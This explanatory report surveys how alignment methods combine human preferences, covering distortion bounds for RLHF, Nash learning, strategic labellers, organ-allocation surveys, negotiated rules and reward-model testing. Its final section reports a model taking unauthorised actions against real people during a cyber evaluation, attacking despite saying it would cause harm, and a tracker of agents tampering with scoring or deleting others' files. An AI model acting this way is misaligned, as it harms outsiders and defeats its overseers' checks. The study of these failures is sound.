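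When preferences are strong, comparisons may not reveal which option has the highest average utility, as an example based on their proof shows. Suppose η is 5 and about 4.8 percent of people get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from every other option. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.02 from each other option. The minority picks A 99 percent of the time, while the majority, which barely cares, picks A's rival 52.5 percent of the time. These effects cancel exactly, so every option wins half its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.048, two and a half times the 0.019 of the others, but if each person answers only one question, the data look like coin tosses and no method can identify A as the best option.

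For this reason, when each person makes one comparison and there are many options, every method has a distortion of at least (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η). Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this lower bound, and for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the lower bound.

| η | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
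|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues found that the loss can grow exponentially with η when developers use the penalty, as they nearly always do. In their example, most comparisons are against an option c that the majority loves. The majority gets some value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority loves b. Because of this minority, b does slightly better against c than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. This does no harm as long as the policy can give c. But if the starting model almost never gives c, the penalty confines the policy to a and b, and it gives b, which is worthless to almost everyone.

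*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, disputes what follows from this. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model gives. It studies RLHF with a cap on the rewards. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution, this method's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Otherwise, the paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

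The reply largely answers the exponential result for developers who follow Lambert's advice and collect comparisons on their own model's answers, but less so for those who reuse comparisons collected for other models. Both papers also take average utility as the goal, so neither does much to address the objections of a minority that opposes averaging. A developer with a different goal needs a different rule and more data. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but that two per person are enough under mild conditions.

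### Alternatives and their costs

The first set of utilities above, where each group gets 1, 0.5 and 0 from its first, second and third choices, is an example of how much the outcome depends on the rule for combining preferences.

| Rule | What people get | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, with strong training | Always B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Nash learning | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
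| Best result for the worst-off group | A a third of the time, otherwise B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A randomly drawn judge decides | A 60% of the time, otherwise B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| A separate policy for each group | A for the majority, B for the minority | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

*Nash learning from human feedback* treats training as a game instead of using a single score. Two policies each give an answer, and a randomly chosen judge picks the better one. The aim is a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the policy always gives that answer. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

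Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whatever the starting model and however the comparisons were chosen. Such a policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility, so its own average utility cannot be far lower. But this guarantee covers only the worst case. In the table, Nash learning has the lowest average, and the minority gets its last choice every time. Training is also more complicated because the policy has to play against versions of itself. Exact copies of an answer no longer affect the result, but near-copies still can.

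Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward cannot represent diverse preferences. They instead learn several reward models and train the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This lowers the average reward, and someone has to define the groups.

A softer version maximises average utility while keeping each person's utility from falling below a floor. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested it on 2,387 people's preferences among chatbot answers. Both RLHF and a policy chosen for the highest average left some people worse off than if the system had picked answers at random. A floor prevented this, but raising it lowered the average, and most of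 that fall came from protecting a small number of people.

A chatbot can serve each group of users separately, which gives the best result in the table. But groups overlap. A user may be a doctor, a parent and a French speaker, and ten such groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, most with too little data to learn from. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found a way to train one policy that gives every group the optimal distortion guarantee. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, though a very small group still requires a lot of data. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

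The method needs data on which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the guarantee is no better than before. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about users brings real improvement, but that methods like DPO cannot learn the best single policy both reliably and from a modest amount of data. Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting a reward to each individual, as some developers do, may narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalisation also cannot settle a shared decision, such as which one patient receives a donor heart when stakeholders disagree.

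### People who answer strategically

People may stop answering honestly once they know their answers decide something. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, the reward model chose B. If slightly more than a third of the majority pretended to rank B below C, B's Borda score would drop below A's 0.6, and A would win.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single person can do far more damage than this. It proves that people can gain by lying under two methods designed for diverse preferences, MaxMin-RLHF and one that maximises average utility. Under the second method, one dishonest labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

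A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the achievable average utility. Their proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Everyone else may hate that voter's choice, and the two fixed options may both be nearly worthless.

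One proposed compromise estimates how much weight each labeller gives to every feature and takes the median. A labeller already at one extreme gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median doesn't change. The method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as labellers and data increase, but only if a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. Heart allocation doesn't meet this condition, because its aims conflict.

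Wojtowicz and colleagues study simpler rules, such as holding a separate vote on every decision or letting a randomly drawn judge make it. If utilities are weighted sums of features, nobody gains by lying under either rule. Ordinary RLHF is close to the random-judge rule, since training from even odds at a tilt strength of 1 is equivalent to drawing a judge at random. The incentive to exaggerate appears when developers then select the policy with the best estimated result for the group.

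The weakness of using a random judge is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If a few people care enormously and everyone else leans slightly the other way, the few will usually lose, and the resulting distortion has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined how often this happens in four sets of real choices. In one, people chose between pairs of kidney patients described by five features, such as years of life gained and years spent waiting. They mostly agreed on the direction in which each feature should count and differed in how strongly they felt, so a random judge lost only a limited share of the achievable utility. People disagreed about direction much more when they judged chatbot answers or the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a car should spare in a crash.

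If the people consulted about heart transplants agree with one another as much as the kidney respondents did, they might lose little by adopting a rule that resists manipulation. But surgeons, hospitals and patients' families may well disagree more. Whichever rule they adopt, somebody has to set its weights and floors, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who that should be. They point out that developers who pool anonymous judgements have already set the weights by choosing whom to hire as labellers.

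## The case for asking people about results or rules instead of single decisions

Researchers have to decide what to ask people before they can combine the answers. They could ask a transplant surgeon which of two patients should get a heart, which of two sets of yearly results is better, or what rules every hospital should follow. The surgeon's sincere answers to these questions could conflict. For example, she might choose the sicker patient in every pair but prefer the yearly results of a policy that often passes over the sickest patients.

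In reward learning, people normally judge single decisions or answers. Some researchers would rather have people judge results and let a computer find the decisions that produce them. Others want people to agree on rules, because people care how a system treats them as well as how things turn out.

### Judging single decisions

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used public judgements to break these ties.

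The researchers first asked 100 people online which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Respondents most often named age, health-related behaviour and general health as acceptable. Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each participant judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94 percent of comparisons. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56 percent, ahead of a 30-year-old heavy drinker whose skin cancer was in remission, who won 43.5 percent.

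When the researchers simulated an exchange using weights fitted to these choices, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the eight profiles in the same order. The order strongly affected patients whose combination of blood types made them hard to match. The small effect of the exact weights is reassuring for a tie-breaker, but less so for a composite score like the one for lungs, where the weights do much more than break ties. Freedman and colleagues had also decided in advance that increasing the number of transplants always took priority, so participants never had to weigh the number of transplants against who received them.

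Freedman and colleagues used the first survey to screen out unacceptable attributes, but it was a weak filter. More people wanted the policy to consider a patient's contribution to society than objected to it (7 to 3), and likewise for a criminal record (9 to 4). Both dropped out only because few people had mentioned them. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describes a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s. Its members relied heavily on their own ideas of social worth, which gave great weight to economic status.

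The US transplant system asks people about attributes instead of patients when setting priorities for lungs. According to the official description that Zilberstein and colleagues quote, participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which matters more for a patient's priority if all else is equal. A technique called the analytic hierarchy process turns their answers into the weights of the composite score. Anyone can take part, but the question is hard to answer well, because whether distance matters more than blood type surely depends on whether the difference in distance is 50 miles or 900.

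The food charity 412 Food Rescue provides a more encouraging example. Its volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it, and someone has to choose who receives each donation. Choosing the nearest organisation shortens the drive, but always doing so would leave others with less. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with the charity's donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. Each participant built a computer model of how they thought donations should be matched. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients on its participant's behalf, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into a recommendation for the staff, with an explanation.

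Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and thought it fair. The algorithm distributed food from past donations more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. However, Lee and colleagues found that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

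The participants in this project knew the work well and could easily picture the main effects of each choice. Choosing between two heart patients is harder, because the choice also affects patients outside the comparison.

### Judging long-run results

Suppose a heart of blood type O becomes available, and two patients need it. One has type AB and could accept a heart of any blood type, while the other has type O and can accept only type O. If the AB patient is slightly sicker, a volunteer may well choose that patient. But repeating this choice over a year would leave patients with type O waiting much longer, which the volunteer might not want.

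Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions about single decisions mix means with ends. The volunteer in this example has to guess how an allocation system works in order to say what it should achieve. The researchers propose that stakeholders judge only the results and that a computer then search for the policy that best achieves the results they prefer.

Their study describes a policy by six yearly results: the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the distance hearts travel, and the transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups (patients from poor communities and patients who are biologically hard to match). In one question, compared with option A, option B led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and more years of life per heart, but also to 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and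 55 fewer for patients from poor communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The researchers assume that a person's utility for a set of results is a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is one of the six results, rescaled so that higher is better, and the weights w add up to 1. The aim is to find a person's weights with as few questions as possible.

In the first phase, every answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose there are two aims, with weights w and 1 − w, and someone prefers the results (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). Then 0.8w + 0.6(1 − w) must be at least 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w), so w must be at least 0.5, which eliminates half of the possibilities. The program then looks for a question that divides the remaining possibilities near the middle, and continues for up to 30 questions.

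The first phase works quickly, but it can stall before the weights are precise. The second phase searches for the person's favourite set of results. If the program considers only sets of results whose squares add up to 1, the favourite is always proportional to the person's weights. Someone who weights two aims in the ratio 3 to 4 likes (0.6, 0.8) best. The program starts with millions of candidates and discards those that the earlier answers rule out. It then has the person sort a small random sample by comparing pairs. The order implies that many candidates the person never saw are worse than the current favourite, so the program discards those too, and repeats until few are left. Unlike the first phase, this phase has a limit on the expected number of questions. In simulations with unreliable answers, the combined method had 30 percent less error than a competing method that needed about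 as few questions.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions on average (between 17 and 74). Another 22 gave up, after 8 questions on average. More than half of those who finished had doctorates, so they do not represent the patients, families and surgeons with a stake in the system well.

The researchers combined the answers by averaging everyone's weights. Maximising the averaged utility function is the same as maximising average utility if everyone's weights are on the same scale. This gives each person an equal say but ignores how much each cares about the outcome overall. The average also hides disagreement. The weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared a great deal about it and most very little.

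To find a policy, the researchers first computed the best possible allocation of hearts for January to March 2019, knowing in full which patients and donors would appear. They trained a neural network to imitate that allocation without this knowledge, then tested the network in a simulation of the rest of 2019. They also tested a simple "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life.

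| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
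| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best achievable | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The current policy achieves 66 percent of the utility that perfect foresight would allow, and the optimised policy achieves 95 percent. But the greedy policy reaches 92 percent without using the survey, which is about nine tenths of the improvement. The survey mainly helped the two disadvantaged groups, who received more transplants under the optimised policy than under the greedy one. The survey also gave a reason to value years of life so highly.

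The scores depend on the opinions of these 26 people. The researchers trained the new policy to maximise the same utility function they used to grade it, while the experts who wrote the current policy were not aiming at that function. The years of life gained are statistical estimates, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived under a different decision.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

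A weighted sum keeps the exchange rate between two aims constant. If one more year of life per heart makes up for a five-point drop in waiting-list survival when survival is at 90 percent, it must also make up for that drop at 50 percent. A weighted sum can't represent the preferences of someone who wants a guaranteed minimum for poor communities and cares less about further increases, or of someone who cares mainly about the gap between groups.

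Zilberstein and colleagues chose this form partly because it keeps the survey short. They prove that if utility could be any function that never falls when a result improves, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of aims.

They also tested the weights on ten new questions per person. The weighted sum predicted 76 percent of the answers exactly, or 80 percent excluding the answers "too close to call". Half of the participants had explained some of their choices in writing, so the researchers gave language models these explanations along with the earlier answers. The best model predicted 79 percent of this group's new answers, compared with 82 percent for the weighted sum. This modestly supports the weighted sum, but it does not show that people's preferences have this form, because language models may be poor at predicting a person's choices from a few dozen examples.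 Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* that a type of model that fails to capture how people make moral decisions can be less accurate and make people lose trust in an AI system.

A deeper objection is that people also care how a decision is reached. Das describes three principles that institutions use to allocate scarce goods: greatest need, best final outcome and greatest gain. Suppose patient A would live for half a year without a heart transplant and 4 years with one, B for 2 years or 10, and C for 6 years or 12. A has the greatest need, B would gain the most and C would have the best final outcome. Transplant systems commonly put the sickest first, even though treating less sick patients earlier might give better results overall. Das explains that passing over the sickest makes people feel they could be abandoned,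 which is thought to harm social cohesion.

The heart study's utility function can't capture this concern, because it rates two policies equally if they lead to the same six results, even if only one puts the sickest first. The current US policy sorts patients into priority levels, mainly by urgency, blood type and distance, and then by waiting time. A patient who misses out can learn that someone else was in a higher level or had waited longer. The optimised policy adds the output of a neural network to each patient's predicted gain in years of life, which is much harder to explain to a patient.

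Supporters of asking about results have some good replies. If people worry about process because it affects public trust, then trust is itself a result, and researchers could include it if they found a way to measure it. Researchers could also consider only policies that people can understand. Zilberstein and colleagues mention recent work on kidney exchange in which people compare the simulated results of policies that are all simple scoring rules. But neither reply addresses the belief that the sickest patient has a right to the next heart regardless of the yearly figures, which researchers can take into account only by asking about rules.

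### Agreeing on rules

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules should be the target of alignment and that preferences are only evidence about them. It points out that people who compare answers for a language model are usually judging how well an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, rather than reporting what they themselves want. More generally, people form preferences from their values and reasons, and these preferences change with context and over time.

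Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward can work well for narrow tasks where people are happy to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries. For other systems, they want all stakeholders to negotiate standards that suit each system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would, which includes respecting its user's choices and refusing to harm others.

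Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that can write copyrighted stories. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy it, most may say yes, and adding up their answers would favour building it. A negotiated standard could instead give copyright holders a veto. The researchers also expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking every possible outcome.

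If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. They add that each party can run its own system if that system barely affects outsiders. Where a system could do serious harm, they hope the parties will at least agree on minimum safety standards.

These answers are less convincing for heart transplants. Separate systems don't help, because a heart given to one patient can't go to anyone else. Someone would also have to decide what people would hypothetically agree on, and the stakeholders could dispute that decision too. Even a real agreement might not settle the hardest question. Everyone might accept that the most urgent patients come first unless a transplant would be futile, but disagree about what chance of survival counts as futile.

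*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) gives a formal way to combine people's views about rules and results. It treats a decision as a situation x, a rule f and the outcome y that the rule gives in that situation. An axiom is a test that any decision either passes or fails, and each person accepts the decisions that pass their own axiom. For example, "The sickest patient must get this heart" tests the situation and the outcome, while "Hospitals must always put the sickest first" tests the rule. A hospital's decision could fail the second axiom even when the sickest patient happened to get the heart.

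The obvious way to combine such axioms, satisfying as many people as possible, works if everyone's axiom concerns the rule, or if everyone's concerns the situation and outcome, but it can fail when the two kinds are mixed. Abramowitz and Mattei give an example with three people, adapted here to donor hearts. Ana wants the heart to go to the sickest patient if that patient is likely to survive the operation, and otherwise to the patient who would gain most. She does not mind which rule produces that outcome. Ben accepts only the rule "always the sickest", and Chloe accepts only "always the greatest gain".

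| Rule in use | Sickest patient likely to survive | Sickest patient unlikely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Always the sickest | Ana and Ben accept | Ben accepts |
| Always the greatest gain | Chloe accepts | Ana and Chloe accept |
| Switch between the two | Ana accepts | Ana accepts |

If a hospital uses Ben's rule in the first situation and Chloe's in the second to please two people each time, it is following the switching rule, which only Ana accepts. Telling Ben "we gave it to the sickest, as your rule requires" would mislead him about what the hospital would have done in the other situation. Abramowitz and Mattei call this *counterfactual deception*. Their work is theoretical, and they leave open how to find out people's axioms in practice. The axioms also give only a yes or no, so they don't measure how strongly a person objects to a decision.

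Written standards for AI behaviour are already in use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. An earlier version, presented in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, explains how a model should balance users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. OpenAI intended that part to cover every reason its models should refuse a user's or developer's request. The same version also gives default guidance on formatting and conversational style.

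The document resembles the role-specific standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, and publishing it lets outsiders see what they might object to. OpenAI says it wants more people to help shape AI, but it sets the boundaries itself, so the document falls well short of a standard that all stakeholders have negotiated. A written standard also leaves a lot to interpretation. Respect for users' autonomy can conflict with caution about harm when a user wants help with something risky, and a model still has to learn from examples or judges which should prevail.

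### Who chooses the options

All these methods can ask people for their views without letting them say what they most want to say. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) makes this objection using the example of San Francisco's schools. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy these preferences as efficiently as possible. The city hoped this would make classrooms more diverse and access to good schools more equal. By 2018, the school board had voted to redesign the system because many families were unhappy with it and it was achieving neither goal.

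Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that ranking schools took a lot of time. There were 72 elementary schools to consider, and many parents went on several tours. White, better-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools seen as the best. Families without a car were limited to schools they could reach. A council of African American parents wanted the district to create strong programmes in neglected neighbourhoods, but they could not express that by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

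The heart study is open to some of the same criticism. The researchers chose the six aims with clinical experts, and participants could not add others. Almost half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and people with little spare time may have been especially likely to drop out. However, the study improves on the school system by asking about hypothetical results that no existing policy needs to achieve. Participants can therefore ask for something better than what is available, as long as it falls under one of the six aims.

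Other studies give people a say in the options. Freedman and colleagues let the public propose the attributes, but gave age as an example, which probably made more people propose it. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) instead has people develop their criteria in conversation with a language model. In one experiment, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples near its neighbours' orchards and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. The model predicted what each person's judgement depended on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it picked up litter. People could then revise their definitions of respectful behaviour. These definitions varied widely, and the system captured them significantly more accurately than the methods it was compared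 with. However, a model that suggests criteria may also influence which ones people adopt.

Robertson and Salehi still think collecting preferences can build trust when stakeholders have roughly equal power and resources, and they cite the food-donation project in support. For schools, they suggest letting families weight features such as distance and language programmes, or give their views on the algorithm's settings, such as whether siblings or neighbours get priority. They also want public discussion of which features and goals to include.

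Forecasts of results could help with that discussion. In 2014, Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed San Francisco officials simulations of a proposal to give local children priority over those from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations indicated that the change would make access to education less equal, and the officials rejected the proposal. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have such tools too, so they can ask their own questions about a policy's effects.

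## The case for testing the learned reward and behaviour directly

San Francisco's officials could reject a harmful proposal because someone had simulated its effects first. Some researchers want developers and regulators to check the effects of every learned decision procedure in the same way before it is used. A car has to pass a crash test however carefully its engineers worked, and on this view an AI system should also have to pass tests, whether its reward came from paid contractors, a vote among stakeholders or a written standard.

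The main argument is that better methods of producing the reward can't guarantee a good policy, because errors can enter through the judgements, the reward model or the training of the policy. A test of the finished system can catch an error from any of these sources, even if the tester doesn't know which. Outsiders can also run many of the tests without relying on the developer's account of the training. Testing is useful even to people who disagree about what the policy should aim for. A surgeon and a patient may want different weights in a composite score, but both will want to know whether the policy follows the weights the hospital chose.

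### Accuracy on new comparisons

The simplest test of a reward model is to count how often it gives the higher score to the answer the judges preferred, using comparisons that were not used in training. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, lets developers compare reward models in this way. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), paired a better and a worse answer to each prompt, so random guessing would be right half the time.

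*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unused questions from real chatbot users. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another set of questions has several correct answers. If the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. The best model in the comparison averaged 84.1 percent, with 98.4 percent for staying on topic but only 66.3 percent for precise instructions.

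Whether a high benchmark score leads to a good policy depends on how developers use the reward model. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without further training. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt. The benchmark score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

The benchmark predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train the same starting model with 17 different reward models. Weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they suited the policy being trained. A reward model from a different family of language models than the policy often failed to improve it at all, even with a top score. Other benchmarks had the same weakness. *How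 to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after training.

A reward model can be accurate on most comparisons and still produce a bad policy. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, and a reward model ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It misorders only the 999 pairs that include this answer, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 99.8 percent. Best-of-16 sampling rarely selects the worst answer, because a random sample of 16 contains it only 1.6 percent of the time, but a policy trained hard enough on the reward will give it almost every time.

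Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Two reward models that always correctly score answer A above answer B are both perfectly accurate, even if the gap is 0.01 in one and ln 3, or about 1.10, in the other. With a tilt strength of 4 and even starting odds, the first produces a policy that gives A 51 percent of the time, and the second produces one that gives A 98.8 percent of the time. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model to their own system instead of using the model itself.

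### The distance between two rewards

Another approach is to measure how far the learned reward is from the right one. Simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Doubling every reward, or adding potential-based rewards for progress, changes the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore remove any potential-based rewards and then calculate the correlation ρ between what remains of the two functions. Their distance, called EPIC, is

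distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose four outcomes are really worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 0, 1, 2.1 and 2, while another scores them 0, 1, 10 and 2. Both rank five of the six pairs correctly, so they are equally accurate, but their distances from the true reward are 0.19 and 0.54. The difference matters when a policy has to take risks. A policy that maximises the second model's expected score would give up the fourth outcome for a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the third outcome and a 70 percent chance of the first, because the model scores the gamble at 3 and the fourth outcome at 2. The gamble is really worth 0.6 and the fourth outcome 3. A policy that maximises the first model's expected score would keep the fourth outcome.

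Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits the loss from optimising one instead of the other, but the limit is useful only if the comparison covers the situations that the policies will reach. A greater difficulty is that the tester needs the right reward to compare with, and people use reward learning because they can't write that reward down. Distances are therefore most useful in games with a known score, or for comparing two learned rewards, such as one from surgeons' judgements and one from patients'.

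### A few questions that certify a policy

Testers could avoid some of these problems by checking whether a policy makes the right decisions, regardless of the numbers behind them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a "driver's test" for AI agents that uses as few questions as possible. They count an agent as exactly aligned in a given environment if its policy is optimal under the human's reward.

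For example, suppose a panel judges heart patients by the years of life they would gain from a transplant and their risk of dying without one. The panel gives 10 percentage points of risk the same weight as two years of life. Let y be the weight a policy gives to one year and r the weight it gives to 10 points of risk. The panel's own weights then satisfy r = 2y. The hospital will face only four choices, each between two patients.

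| Panel's choice, compared with the other patient | Condition for the policy to agree | Does the test need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 3 more years, has 10 points less risk | 3y > r | Yes |
| Gains 1 year less, has 10 points more risk | r > y | Yes |
| Gains 1 more year, has 10 points more risk | y + r > 0 | No |
| Gains 5 more years, has 10 points less risk | 5y > r | No |

The first two conditions require r to be between y and 3y. This is possible only if y is positive, and the other two conditions then hold, so two questions are enough to certify a policy for all four choices. A policy with r = 1.5y passes, although its weights differ from the panel's, and one with r = 4y fails the first question. A tie counts as a failure, because a policy with both weights at zero would have no reason to choose the right patient.

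Brown and colleagues apply the same idea to sequences of decisions. For each action, they add up the features the agent can expect to collect afterwards, counting later ones less. If Φ(a) is this total for the best action and Φ(b) the total for a worse one, the agent's weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair in every situation. A computer then removes the conditions that follow from others. In one simulated world, an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal worth 50. It loses 1 on each ordinary square and 50 on each square of water. Two questions are enough here as well. One checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and the other that it prefers ordinary squares to water.

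The certificate depends on strong assumptions. The agent must always choose what is best under some fixed reward, and its answers must reflect the reward it acts on. That reward must be a weighted sum of features that the agent shares with the human, though the features can be complicated. The panel must also know its own weights.

Even then, the certificate covers only the environment the tester designed it for. Suppose the hospital faces a fifth choice, between a patient with 2.5 more years of life and a patient with 10 more points of risk. The panel would choose the first patient, but a policy with r = 2.9y, which passed the test, would choose the second. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can cover every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester has to see the agent's entire policy in both.

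Watching single actions can't certify an agent, since one that sometimes acts at random may act correctly during the test and wrongly later. Brown and colleagues also tried an approximate test in a driving simulator, for people who can't state their weights. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study using real people's preferences reached 72 percent accuracy.

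### What models say and what they do

The assumption that an agent's answers reflect the reward behind its actions looks doubtful for current language models. While the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) identifies such actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that they caused no real-world harm.

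Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation and asked the model about the evaluation's scope. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so its stated judgement did not reliably predict its behaviour. It also often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

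A model could therefore pass a questionnaire about acceptable behaviour and then do what it has just condemned. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Gray Swan's tracker measures how agents behave. Its cheating test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та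 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
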